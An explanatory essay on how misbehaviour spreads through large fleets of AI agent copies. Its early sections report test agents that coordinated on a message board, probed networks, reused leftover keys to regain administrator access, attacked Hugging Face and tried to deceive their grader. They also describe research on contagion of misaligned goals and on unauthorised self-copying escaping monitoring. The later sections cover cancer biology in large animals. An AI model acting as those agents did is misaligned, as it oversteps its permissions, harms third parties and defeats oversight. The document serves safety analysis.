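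No agent alerted a human, and a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. If the agents had decided independently, the rule of three would put the chance of an agent reporting the others below about 0.23%. But they weren't independent, and some saw no way to contact anyone, so the rate could be much higher elsewhere. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that copies will report one another without special training or an easy way to do it.

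### The alerts that didn't stop it

| Date in 2026 | Warning sign | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Its report describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents probing the internal network | Staff traced this to ExploitGym and the message board, but let the test continue |
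| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after the agents' traffic had crashed the package store | Staff replaced the store, which erased the messages, and restarted tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity | Staff stopped the test and found evidence the next day that linked the agents to Hugging Face |

None of these alerts came during the attack. OpenAI didn't know that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

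The early responses treated the problem mainly as a security hole. OpenAI says its incident leaders didn't realise at the time how important the communication between agents was. Staff fixed the hole and erased the board, but the models still tended to look for other agents, and a new board appeared within about two days. Anderson suggests that shutting down such groups may favour the most persistent and covert ones. One case can't establish that, but it shows that clearing the environment isn't enough if the cause is in the weights.

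On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping every earlier agent would not have prevented this, because the keys and code would still have been in the store.

### How far the case applies to ordinary use

OpenAI ran this test without the safeguards it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the production software and instructions made a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Few agents in ordinary use get hacking tasks, but if the fleet grew by the same factor, the expected number of attackers would return to its earlier level.

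About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, also running with reduced safeguards. The behaviour is not limited to OpenAI's models. Anderson reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test, instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created.

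The agents tried hard to deceive the automated grader, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. The case shows that copies can organise a serious attack for something as trivial as a test score, but it doesn't show whether they would cooperate in pursuit of power.

There were also limits to what the investigators could establish. METR had too many transcripts to read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. It found that this model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. OpenAI hasn't published the prompt it gave the agents.

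### One discovery that everyone can use

METR thinks the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, however long it ran. But Anderson cites results from Anthropic in which groups of agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as separate agents that processed the same amount of text. Even if working together doesn't speed up discovery, it lets more agents exploit what one of them finds.

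Suppose that each of 700 agents has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way into a company's systems. If they work alone, the expected number that get in is 0.7. If they share their discoveries, all 700 can get in as soon as one finds a way. There is a 50% chance that at least one will, so the expected number rises to about 350.

With only 70 agents, the expected number of intruders is 0.07 if they work alone and about 4.7 if they share discoveries. A group ten times larger therefore has ten times as many expected intruders without sharing and about 75 times as many with it. When agents share and discoveries are rare, the expected number of intruders grows roughly with the square of the group's size.

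Sharing between copies matters a great deal for harms that need hundreds of defectors, but less for harms that need only one, because it doesn't change the chance that at least one agent gets in.

### Groups that behave differently at different sizes

Contact between copies can also change how a group behaves even when no copy discovers anything. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had copies of a model play a naming game. In each round, the program picks two copies at random, and each chooses one of two words. Both gain points if they choose the same word and lose points if they don't. Each copy remembers only its own recent rounds and is not told that it belongs to a group. Even so, most groups eventually settle on a single word.

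The researchers tested four models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, on eleven pairs of words. To study large groups with less computation, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then used these probabilities to run simulations. In an August 2026 account for the university, Quadir says the groups ranged from two agents to a million.

Groups often had preferences that their members didn't have alone. Individual copies of all four models were almost equally neutral between "her" and "his", but groups of QwQ and Phi copies settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama copies settled on "his". A group could also reverse its members' preference. A single copy of Llama preferred "straight" to "gay", but the preference switched to "gay" in groups of six or more, so tests on groups of up to five would have missed the reversal.

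Larger groups were also more predictable. A word that gets ahead by luck in the first few rounds usually wins in a small group, but in a large one the luck averages out and a slight bias in how the model responds to its memories decides the result. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

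Such predictability could help developers, because simulating one large group may be enough to learn what others will do. But it also removes a source of safety, because if many small groups settle on different conventions, only some of them may adopt a harmful one, whereas large groups of the same model would all adopt it.

Choosing between two words is very different from defection. The researchers say that the bias they measured is a mismatch between individual and group preferences, rather than a departure from human values. Flint sees no reason to think that collusion or deception would be unaffected by group size, but the study tested neither. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), a related study, measured how strongly agents followed the majority opinion in groups of 20 to 500, and found that this tendency stayed about the same or grew slightly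 as groups got larger.

### Ideas that pass from agent to agent

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could convert others to a cause. Six agents shared a coding project. The researchers instructed one of them to spread an idea, and at first it could do so only by sending messages. To make the instructions more persuasive, the researchers had another model rewrite them over many generations and kept the versions that spread the idea best. At the end, a judge read each agent's memory file and counted the agent as infected only if the file clearly advocated the idea.

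Harmless ideas spread fairly easily. In one run, a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took up whale welfare and started a project on recording whale sounds. Harmful ideas spread less easily. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among copies of Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among copies of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Ideas also spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which had to pass the idea on to the rest.

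Adding a short warning about such ideas to an agent's instructions made the agent almost completely immune to them. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the threat is real but limited for now, and fairly easy to defend against. Anderson thinks the result may partly reflect how hard it is to invent an idea that would spread in a real group of agents. The OpenAI agents didn't need much persuading, because the message board offered them help with a problem they already had.

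A warning may also be less useful if there is no visible idea to warn about. Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) studied *subliminal* spread, in which one agent shifts another's inclinations through text that seems unrelated to those inclinations. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that biases can spread between agents in this way. Anderson notes that subliminal spread would be much harder to filter or monitor than open persuasion.

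Agents can also influence later agents by leaving something in a memory that those agents read. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), misaligned goals survived 100 unrelated sessions and passed to more capable models. Having a Claude Opus model audit the memories cut the propagation rate from 71% to 34%. Removing the memory cut it to 11% rather than zero, because the goals also spread through ordinary files.

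### The arithmetic of spread

Let m be the average number of other copies that each defector recruits or creates. If one copy defects on its own, it leads to m more defectors on average, those lead to m² more, and so on. As long as m is below 1, the outbreak eventually dies out, and its expected size, including the first defector, is:

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

| Average recruits per defector (m) | Expected size of an outbreak | Chance that it reaches 100 defectors |
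|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | practically zero |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.14% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.7% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7% |

The last column assumes that the number of recruits per defector follows a Poisson distribution. With m = 0.9, 41% of outbreaks never spread beyond the first copy, and the average size is ten only because a few outbreaks become very large. If a few agents do most of the recruiting, as organisers did on OpenAI's message board, outbreak sizes vary even more.

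If N copies each have a probability p of defecting unprompted on a given day, the expected number of defectors from the outbreaks that start that day is Np/(1 − m). A fleet ten times larger still starts ten times as many outbreaks. The total is also very sensitive to m when m is close to 1. Raising m from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the expected number of defectors, just as doubling the fleet would.

Even an m below 1 can be dangerous when a harm needs many defectors. Suppose a fleet averages one unprompted defection a day. If the copies have no contact, a hundred will practically never defect on the same day. With m = 0.9, the fleet will have an outbreak of a hundred or more defections about once every two months, although an outbreak may be spread over several days.

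If each misbehaving copy recruits more than one other on average (m > 1), an outbreak can keep growing until there are no copies left to recruit, but it can also die out early by chance. With m = 1.1, about 82% of outbreaks die out early, so there is a 14% chance that ten in a row will. An operator who has seen ten small outbreaks therefore can't be sure that the next one will be small too.

In the simplest epidemic model, where any copy can reach any other, an outbreak that doesn't die out early infects about the same share of the fleet whatever the fleet's size. For m = 1.5 that share is about 58%, or 580,000 copies in a fleet of a million and 5.8 million in a fleet of ten million.

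### When a larger fleet means more contacts

Whether m rises with the size of the fleet depends on how the copies communicate. Suppose each defector posts one message on a shared board, and each copy that reads it has a one-in-1,000 chance of joining in. With 500 readers, m is 0.5 and the average outbreak has two defectors. With 900 readers, m is 0.9 and the average is ten. With 2,000 readers, m is 2, and there is an 80% chance of an outbreak that draws in about 1,600 copies. The outbreak grows because more copies read each message, even though each reader is no more likely to join in than before.

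Now suppose the copies work in separate teams of six and can't contact anyone outside their team. A defector can reach at most five others, so even if each has a 10% chance of joining in, m can't exceed 0.5. Adding more teams increases the number of outbreaks but not their size. Which copies can communicate with each other therefore matters at least as much as how many there are. An unplanned channel like OpenAI's package store is especially dangerous because it can connect teams that the developer believes are separate.

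A safeguard can stop outbreaks from growing without preventing every recruitment. If m is 5, a warning that prevents 90% of recruitments lowers it to 0.5. If the two defences against misaligned memories reduced m by the same proportions as they reduced propagation, auditing the memories would lower it from 5 to about 2.4, so outbreaks would still grow. Removing the memories would lower it to about 0.8, which would stop the growth.

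The published figures aren't enough to calculate m for the OpenAI agents. The board grew from one agent to 53 in three hours, but many of those agents may have found it through their own searches of the package store. OpenAI also launched new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, which added to the numbers whether or not the existing agents were recruiting.

### Agents that copy themselves

A defector could also create new defectors by starting copies of itself. Cadotte (2026) studies this mathematically in *Evolutionary AI Control*. In one example, a coding agent is allowed to copy itself to divide up a large job, but a small fraction of the copies start further copies outside the permitted environment. Monitoring removes these unauthorised copies fast enough that each leaves fewer than one successor on average, so every unauthorised line eventually dies out. Cadotte proves that the expected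 number of unauthorised copies can still grow without limit if the authorised population keeps expanding and starting new unauthorised lines. A developer therefore has to control how often new lines start, as well as how long each one lasts.

Testing each kind of agent separately may also give false reassurance. Cadotte shows that two lines can each shrink alone but grow together. Suppose there are two kinds of defector, and each defector produces an average of 0.8 new defectors of its own kind, so either kind would die out alone. If each defector also produces an average of 0.3 defectors of the other kind, it produces 1.1 in total, and the combined outbreak can grow.

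Switching between safe rules can be unsafe for a similar reason. Suppose coding agents can each start two reviewing agents by day, and reviewing agents can each start two coding agents by night, but neither type can start agents at any other time. Under either rule alone, the copying stops after one step. If the rules alternate at the right moments, the number of agents doubles with each switch.

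Copying also allows natural selection. If some variants of an agent make unauthorised copies more often and reproduce faster, they will become a larger share of the population. The average rate of unauthorised copying then rises even if no individual agent changes its behaviour, and the population may no longer meet a safety limit that it originally met.

These proofs are about models and don't establish that deployed agents reproduce in this way. Cadotte says it is uncertain when AI systems will begin to evolve without human direction. But developers can decide in advance who may copy a model, what each copy inherits and which resources it can obtain. Cadotte bases these proposals partly on how animals' bodies control which cells may multiply, and on how that control fails in cancer.

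## Do large animals get less cancer than their size predicts?

Animals provide evidence of how risk changes when the number of near-identical units becomes enormous. All of an animal's cells descend from one fertilised egg and carry nearly the same DNA, much as copies of an AI model share weights. Healthy cells divide only when the body needs them to, and badly damaged ones usually die. A cancer starts when one cell collects mutations that free it from these limits, and its descendants multiply at the body's expense. In *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates* (2023), Compton, Harris and colleagues describe cancers as cheaters in a cooperative system.

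Cancer is more like independent defection than a common-cause failure, because cells mostly acquire their mutations separately. One cell is enough to start a fatal cancer, so an animal's risk is the probability that at least one of its cells turns cancerous. *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale* (Simons, 2025) calculates this with the same formula that gives a fleet's chance of at least one defection. If each cell had a one-in-a-million chance of turning cancerous, an animal with only three million cells would have a 95% risk, and large animals have trillions of cells or more.

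### Peto's observation

In the 1970s, the British epidemiologist Richard Peto studied how tumours form in mice after long exposure to a cancer-causing chemical. People have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, so Peto wondered why they don't get vastly more cancer (Tollis, Boddy and Maley, 2017, *Peto's Paradox*).

The size of the puzzle depends on how cancer develops. For most adult cancers, a line of cells has to collect five or six mutations, each known as a *hit*. Suppose that each hit has a small probability u of occurring in any given year. After t years, a cell line has a particular hit with a probability of about ut, and all six with a probability of about (ut)^6. An animal with twice as many cells has twice as many lines in which this could happen. Lynch (2025), in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*,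 gives Peto's approximation for a species' cancer risk K:

K ≈ D × t^6

Here D is body size and t is maximum lifespan. Doubling an animal's size doubles the expected risk, but doubling its lifespan multiplies the risk by 64. The sixth power comes from data on people. Armitage and Doll found in 1954 that cancer rates rise in proportion to the sixth power of age, according to *Peto's paradox revisited* (Balmain, 2022).

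By this formula, a person's cancer risk should be about 700 billion times a mouse's (1,000 × 30^6). If 1% of mice got cancer, the average person would get about seven billion separate cancers. The formula is only meant for small risks, but the model in *Resolving Peto's paradox*, which also works for large ones, gives a similar result. If a mouse has a 1% lifetime risk, an animal with the size and lifespan of a human or a blue whale has a 100% risk, assuming its cells are otherwise the same as the mouse's.

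*Peto's paradox* is the observation that cancer rates do not rise across species as steeply as their cell counts and lifespans predict. Peto suspected the explanation had something to do with "our evolved ability to grow big and live for threescore years and ten".

### Four surveys with different answers

Peto had little data on other species. Researchers have since gathered data from zoos, which routinely perform necropsies (animal autopsies).

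The two earlier surveys found no link between size and cancer. Abegglen and colleagues examined 832 necropsy reports from 36 mammal species in 2015, according to Lynch. Vincze, Colchero and colleagues (2021), in *Cancer risk across mammals*, used records from 191 species and counted a cancer only if a pathologist thought it had contributed to the animal's death. They estimated that cancer would kill 2.86% of animals in a species weighing about a tonne and 3.82% in a species weighing 1 kg with the same lifespan. Doubling life expectancy from 16 to 32 years raised the estimate from 2.80% to 3.72%, whereas it would have risen 64-fold if risk grew with the sixth power of life expectancy. Neither estimated difference was statistically significant.

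The two later surveys found that larger species do get more cancer. Compton and colleagues collected 16,049 necropsies from 292 species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians. In their 2023 preprint, each tenfold increase in body mass was associated with 2.1 percentage points more *neoplasia*, which includes benign and malignant tumours. Malignant tumours, the ones that count as cancer, rose by only 0.65 points, which could have been chance. The published version, *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025), reports that malignancy also increases with mass, but only after controlling for gestation time (length of pregnancy).

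Larger species tend to have longer pregnancies, and species with longer pregnancies tend to get less cancer. This can hide an effect of size until researchers compare species with similar gestation times. However, Compton and colleagues suggest that animals with long pregnancies may invest more in controlling how their cells multiply. If so, adjusting for gestation removes part of the protection that large animals have, and the adjusted result describes a large animal with an unusually short pregnancy rather than a typical one.

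*No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (Butler, Baker and colleagues, 2025) found more cancer in larger species without controlling for gestation. But it used cancer data from Compton and colleagues' study, so neither result independently confirms the other.

| Survey | Sample | Method | More cancer in larger species? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abegglen and colleagues (2015) | 832 necropsies, 36 mammal species | Logistic regression, with no correction for shared ancestry | No |
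| Vincze and colleagues | 11,840 post-mortem records, 191 mammal species | Proportion of deaths involving cancer, corrected for ancestry | No |
| Compton and colleagues | 16,049 necropsies, 292 vertebrate species | Mainly proportion of animals with tumours, corrected for ancestry | Yes for all tumours; for malignant ones, after controlling for gestation |
| Butler and colleagues | 263 vertebrate species from the same records | Number of tumours, corrected for ancestry | Yes |

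### Why the method affects the answer

Related species can't be counted as independent evidence, because they may have inherited the same defence against cancer from one ancestor. Low cancer rates in four kinds of antelope, for example, may amount to one observation rather than four. Lynch points out that Abegglen and colleagues did not account for this. The other three surveys corrected for it using a family tree of the species.

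Small samples also make cancer rates hard to estimate. The median malignancy rate across the species in Compton and colleagues' study was 3.2%, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's release *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrate Species Decreases With Gestation Time*. If a species has that rate and researchers examine 20 animals, the smallest sample the study allowed, they have a 52% chance of finding no cancer. If they find one case, the rate appears to be 5%. Vincze and colleagues recorded no cancer deaths in 47 of their 191 species, but they found cancer in almost every species with more than 82 records. One exception was the blackbuck, an antelope with no cancer deaths in 196 records. By the rule of three, even that result only puts its rate below about 1.5%.

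Vincze and colleagues analysed the proportion of animals in each species that had cancer, as did Compton and colleagues in their main analysis. Their methods assume that errors follow a bell curve, which fits poorly when many proportions are zero and none can be negative. Vincze and colleagues handled the zeros in a separate step, and Compton and colleagues gave more weight to species with more necropsies, but Lynch still considers this type of method unsuitable. Butler and colleagues instead modelled the number of cancers, accounting for how many animals the pathologists had examined. In such a model, finding no cancer in 200 animals is much stronger evidence of a low rate than finding none in 20.

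Different methods can give different answers from the same data. According to a passage from the published Compton study, quoted in the magazine Cancerworld, the link between size and cancer appeared only when the researchers controlled for gestation or used binomial regression, which also works with counts. But Lynch describes a survey by Bulls and colleagues that used counts from 1,060 species and found a link with body size only in amphibians.

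The results also depend on which tumours researchers count. *Paradoxical indeed* (Compton, Vincze and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which about 41% of Asian elephants had tumours of some kind, while estimates for malignant tumours ranged from 0.4% to 14.6%. Amy Boddy, who helped collect the data that Butler and colleagues used, asks in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows that larger species do develop more cases of cancer* whether the extra cancers in larger species kill the animals.

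Large animals may not get less cancer than their size predicts. Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, reanalysed seven datasets using counts. Malignant tumours were more common in larger mammals in Compton and colleagues' data, but deaths from cancer were slightly less common in larger mammals in Vincze and colleagues' data. Dujon and colleagues suggest that a tumour may have to grow larger to kill a large animal, or that zoos may take better care of their large animals.

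Dujon and colleagues also tested how much the results depended on which species happened to have many necropsies. In each of 50 simulations, they kept every species' measured cancer rate but shuffled the sample sizes among species. The rise in malignancy among mammals was statistically significant in 42 simulations. The fall in cancer deaths was significant in 45 or 30, depending on how they measured deaths. In birds, the rise in malignancy was significant in only 8 simulations with one dataset and 12 with the other. They conclude that the current data can neither confirm nor reject Peto's paradox.

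Zoo data has some problems that better statistics cannot fix. Zoo animals have unusual diets, get less exercise and may receive contraceptives that affect their risk of cancer. Compton and colleagues found that most animals with tumours died before reaching their species' average lifespan, which is evidence against the common worry that zoo animals live long enough to get cancers they would never get in the wild. None of the mammal datasets that Dujon and colleagues reanalysed includes a species heavier than 4,800 kg, so we can't tell from them whether the great whales get less cancer than expected.

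### A small rise compared with an enormous prediction

Much of the dispute is over the definition of Peto's paradox. Butler and colleagues take it to mean that cancer has no association with body size, so any increase in cancer with size is evidence against it. In *Paradoxical indeed*, Compton, Vincze and colleagues reply that Peto was asking why people don't get many orders of magnitude more cancer than mice. On this reading, a modest increase with size leaves most of the paradox unexplained.

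Simons makes the same argument using Butler and colleagues' own results. The cancer rate rises from roughly 2.5% to 7% across species that differ about 3,000-fold in mass. If every cell had the same risk, a 2.5% rate in the smallest species would make cancer practically certain in the largest, even ignoring their longer lives.

Butler and colleagues' model for birds and mammals also shows the gap. It estimates that the expected number of cancers grows in proportion to body mass to the power 0.126. The exponent would be 1 if each cell carried a fixed risk and the number of cells grew in proportion to mass. The last column below uses 0.221, the top of their 95% interval.

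| Increase in body mass | Increase in cancer with a fixed risk per cell | Butler and colleagues' estimate | Top of their range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 1,000-fold | 2.4-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 1,000,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | 5.7-fold | 21-fold |

A cancer rate can't exceed 100%, so predictions above that mean that every animal would get cancer. Even with that limit, the observed rise is so small that statistical uncertainty about the slope can't plausibly explain its difference from the predictions.

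Butler and colleagues accept that large animals get less cancer than a fixed risk per cell would imply. They also found that birds and mammals whose body size evolved rapidly had less cancer than others of the same size, which they interpret as a sign of better defences. They associate this rapid evolution with a 56% reduction in the predicted cancer rate of the Asian elephant, compared with 12% for a small fruit bat. *Paradoxical indeed* objects that the measure doesn't distinguish increases in body size from decreases. A species that shrank quickly might keep strong defences inherited from larger ancestors, while one that grew quickly might not yet have evolved the defences it needs.

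The strict version of the paradox, that cancer doesn't rise with size at all, is therefore in doubt. The evidence for a rise is reasonable in mammals but weak in birds, and the rise may not extend to deaths from cancer. The weaker version, that cancer rises far less than the number of cells predicts, is much more secure. Even Dujon and colleagues, who are the most cautious about the data, think better measurements will very likely confirm it.

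The evidence on lifespan points the same way. The formula predicts that cancer rates rise much more steeply with lifespan than with size. Yet Butler and colleagues found no significant link between a species' longevity and its cancer rate, although they had longevity data for only 177 species. Dujon and colleagues found a link in reptiles and amphibians, but not in mammals or birds.

It is harder to establish how far large animals fall below the prediction, because nobody knows exactly what the prediction should be. A precise prediction would require knowing how many cells an animal of each species has, how often they divide, how often a division causes a mutation and how many mutations it takes to cause each type of cancer. For example, if cells in large animals acquire mutations more slowly than mouse cells, a prediction based on mouse cells will be too high. Large animals have a low cancer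 risk per cell either way, but this uncertainty affects how biologists explain it.

### Why taller people get more cancer

Within a species, larger individuals do get more cancer. Taller people get more than shorter people, and large dogs get more than small dogs. Dujon and colleagues write that in both species the increase is about as large as the model of accumulating hits predicts. A tall person has more cells than a short person but roughly the same defences, so each extra cell adds to the risk, whereas an elephant differs from a mouse in its defences as well as its size.

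The low cancer rates of large species show only that a much larger number of cells can have a similar total risk if the risk per cell falls enough. Running more copies of an unchanged model with unchanged safeguards does not lower the risk per copy, so these rates are no reason to expect the fleet's total risk to stay flat. The fleet is more like a taller person, who has more cells than a shorter person and, on average, a higher risk of cancer.

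In *Size, longevity and cancer*, Wensink (2016) argues that the paradox is circular, because large, long-lived animals exist only because they resist cancer. If a lineage had grown larger without better defences, its members would have died of cancer more often, and natural selection would have acted against their size. The surveys therefore include only the large species whose defences were good enough. No similar process keeps AI fleets from outgrowing their safeguards, since a company can run ten times as many instances within months without making any of them safer.

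## How do elephants and whales suppress cancer?

Biologists trying to explain why large animals have such a low cancer risk per cell have mainly studied elephants and the bowhead whale, an Arctic species that can weigh over 80 tonnes and live for more than 200 years. The two animals seem to rely on quite different defences.

### Where a body can stop a cancer

The body has more than one chance to prevent or respond to each of the hits that lead to cancer.

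Large animals can suffer less DNA damage. Normal metabolism produces reactive oxygen species, chemicals that can damage DNA. Tollis and colleagues point out that large animals have slower metabolisms than small ones and so produce less of these chemicals, which may explain part of their low cancer risk.

Cells can also repair DNA damage before it becomes a permanent mutation, using separate systems for different kinds of damage. One especially dangerous kind is a double-strand break, which cuts a DNA molecule in two. A cell can join the loose ends directly, often losing some DNA, or use an intact copy of the same sequence as a guide, which is usually more accurate.

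If the damage remains, the cell can stop dividing, temporarily or permanently, or destroy itself in an orderly process called *apoptosis*. Even undamaged cells can usually divide only a limited number of times, because the protective caps on their chromosomes get shorter with each division.

The immune system can then destroy abnormal cells that have escaped these controls. When Tollis and colleagues wrote in 2017, nobody had shown that large species do this better than small ones. Hannah Thomasy reports in The Scientist that capybaras have extra copies of genes that help immune cells attack tumours. But a 65 kg capybara is large only for a rodent, and the extra copies don't prove that its immune system catches more cancers.

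Large animals might also survive some cancers without special defences. A tumour has to grow bigger to kill a bigger animal, which gives its cells more time to mutate. Some of the mutated cells might weaken the tumour by using its blood supply without helping to maintain it. Tollis and colleagues list this as a hypothesis that nobody has confirmed in a large species.

Most of the experiments on elephants and whales concern repair, or the halting and killing of damaged cells.

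### The elephant's extra copies of TP53

The best-known gene for dealing with damaged cells is *TP53*, which carries the instructions for a protein called p53. When a cell's DNA is damaged, p53 stops the cell from dividing, which gives it time for repairs. If the repairs fail, p53 triggers apoptosis. People normally have two working copies of the gene. People with Li-Fraumeni syndrome have only one, and about 90% of them get cancer during their lives.

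African elephants have the same gene as other mammals, plus about 19 *retrogenes*. A retrogene arises when a cell copies a gene's RNA transcript back into DNA and inserts it elsewhere in the genome. Elephants inherit a set from each parent, so every cell has about 40 copies in total.

Sulak, Fong and colleagues (2016), in *TP53 copy number expansion*, estimate that the first retrogene appeared about 64 million years ago, in an ancestor that elephants share with hyraxes and manatees. The number of copies grew rapidly only after about 40 million years ago, as the ancestors of elephants became larger. The extinct American mastodon, which split from the elephant line about 25 million years ago, had an estimated three to eight retrogenes. This timing fits the idea that the extra copies helped elephants grow large, but the evidence comes from a single lineage in which many other things changed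 over the same period.

### Elephant cells die more readily after damage

Abegglen, Caulin and colleagues (2015), in *Potential Mechanisms for Cancer Resistance in Elephants and Comparative Cellular Response*, exposed white blood cells to 2 gray of radiation, about the dose in a typical radiotherapy session. Eighteen hours later, they counted the cells in late apoptosis and subtracted the number expected without radiation. In another experiment, they used doxorubicin, a chemotherapy drug that damages DNA.

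| Source of the cells | *TP53* copies per cell | Apoptosis after radiation | Apoptosis after doxorubicin |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with Li-Fraumeni syndrome | 1 working copy | 2.7% | Not reported |
| Healthy people | 2 | 7.2% | 8.1% |
| African elephant | About 40, with retrogenes | 14.6% | 24.8% |

The elephant's radiation result comes from one animal, tested three times. Six Asian elephants gave a similar result, in which 51% of their cells underwent apoptosis, compared with 24% of human cells, though this count appears to include cells at an earlier stage of dying. The response was weaker in older elephants, but there was only one animal of each age, so Abegglen and colleagues treat the link with age as a hypothesis.

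Radiation caused a similar number of DNA breaks in elephant and human cells, and the breaks disappeared at about the same rate, so greater damage does not explain why elephant cells died more often. Five hours after a smaller dose of radiation, levels of p21, a protein that stops cells from dividing, had risen about 20-fold in elephant cells and 3.5-fold in human cells.

Abegglen and colleagues calculated that a mutation rate 2.17 times lower would offset the effect of an elephant having 100 times as many cells as a person. They suggest that doubling the rate of apoptosis could achieve this. But doubling the number of cells that die doesn't halve the number that survive. By their measure, about 93% of human cells and 85% of elephant cells survived the radiation, so the elephant had only 8% fewer survivors. The explanation could still work if most of the extra cells that died had dangerous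 mutations, but the experiment did not test this.

*How elephants beat cancer* (Gaughran, Pless and Stearns, 2016) points out that a comparison with people also can't show whether elephant cells are unusually sensitive or human cells unusually tough. Sulak and colleagues therefore compared elephant skin cells with those of two relatives, the rock hyrax and the aardvark, and those of an armadillo. They treated the cells with ultraviolet light, or with doxorubicin or another DNA-damaging drug at several doses between 0.5 and 50 micromolar. Elephant cells generally activated p53 and began apoptosis at lower doses than the other animals' cells, which is good evidence that the elephant is the unusual one. The evidence also comes from a research group separate from Abegglen's, which is useful because Abegglen and a colleague have applied for a patent on using elephant *TP53* against cancer.

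### Which copies work

Sulak and colleagues found evidence that elephant cells transcribe at least five of the retrogenes into RNA, the first step in making a protein. Some of these seem active only in certain tissues. All the retrogenes contain an early stop signal, so any protein they produce is incomplete. Ordinary p53 switches other genes on by binding to DNA, which these incomplete proteins probably can't do.

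Even so, some of the copies affect p53 signalling. When Sulak and colleagues suppressed the retrogenes in African elephant cells, p53 signalling after damage fell significantly. Signalling in undamaged cells rose, which suggests that the retrogenes also help keep p53 inactive when there is no damage. Adding one retrogene, *TP53RTG12*, to mouse cells greatly increased their p53 signalling after damage, but increased apoptosis only modestly.

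Researchers agree less on how the copies work. p53 is normally scarce because another protein, MDM2, marks it for destruction. Under the "decoy" hypothesis, retrogene proteins bind to MDM2 and keep it away from p53. Under the "guardian" hypothesis, they bind to p53 and prevent MDM2 from marking it. Sulak and colleagues found that the protein from *TP53RTG12* bound to p53 but not to MDM2, which supports the guardian hypothesis. Abegglen and colleagues found signs that the protein from a copy they call retrogene 9 bound to MDM2, as a decoy would.

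Retrogene 9 may also kill cells directly. Thomasy describes an experiment in which Abegglen put the gene into human cancer cells. Its protein travelled to the mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, and bound to proteins there that trigger apoptosis. *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria* reports the same effect, which the protein causes without switching on any genes.

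The best evidence of function is for *TP53RTG12* and retrogene 9, and it comes mainly from putting them into the cells of other species. Many of the other copies may do nothing. *Chromosome‐level Asian elephant genome assembly and comparative genomics of long‐lived mammals* describes most of them as pseudocopies. Sulak and colleagues think natural selection may have preserved only a few working retrogenes, while the total number grew by chance.

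Elephants also have seven to eleven extra copies of another gene, *LIF*, most of them broken, according to *Beyond the Lab*. *A zombie LIF gene in elephants is up-regulated by TP53* (Vazquez, Sulak and colleagues, 2018) found that one broken copy, *LIF6*, had become functional again. When DNA is damaged, p53 switches on *LIF6*, whose protein moves to the mitochondria and triggers apoptosis. The paper concludes that *LIF6* may have helped make large bodies possible but was not enough on its own. According to Quanta Magazine's *A Zombie Gene Protects Elephants From Cancer*, manatees and hyraxes also have extra copies of *LIF*, but only elephants and their extinct relatives have *LIF6*.

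The elephant's 40 copies of *TP53* are better evidence for a more sensitive response to damage than for 40 independent safeguards, all of which a cancer would have to disable. In experiments, *TP53RTG12* seems to work by strengthening ordinary p53, and *LIF6* needs p53 to switch it on. Both defences would therefore probably fail if a cell lost both its ordinary copies of *TP53*. Retrogene 9 may be an exception, since its protein can trigger apoptosis without switching on genes.

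Elephant cells may also repair their DNA well. *Rapid evolution of genes with anti-cancer functions* cites studies in which elephant cells repaired damage much faster than the cells of smaller mammals. *Enhanced sensitivity, robust p21 activation, and sustained DNA repair responses* suggests that high levels of p21 stop damaged elephant cells from dividing for long enough to repair them, though the researchers want to see whether this applies to other elephant cells. Abegglen and colleagues found no significant difference in repair between elephants and people, but they studied only white blood cells and one kind of damage.

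### Bowhead whales make fewer errors

Whales don't have the elephant's extra copies of *TP53*. In *Evidence for improved DNA repair in long-lived bowhead whale* (2025), Firsanov, Zacher and colleagues investigated whether bowheads have other extra barriers, so that their cells need more hits than human cells to become cancerous. They took fibroblasts, a type of connective-tissue cell, and altered several genes that commonly change in cancer. They then checked whether the cells formed colonies in soft agar, a gel in which normal fibroblasts don't grow, and whether they formed tumours in mice.

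| Change to the cell | Needed in mouse | Needed in human | Needed in bowhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable p53 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disable RB, which restrains cell division | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disable PP2A, which restrains growth signals | No | Yes | No |
| Add telomerase, which maintains the chromosome caps | No | Yes | Yes |
| Overactivate Ras, which promotes growth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
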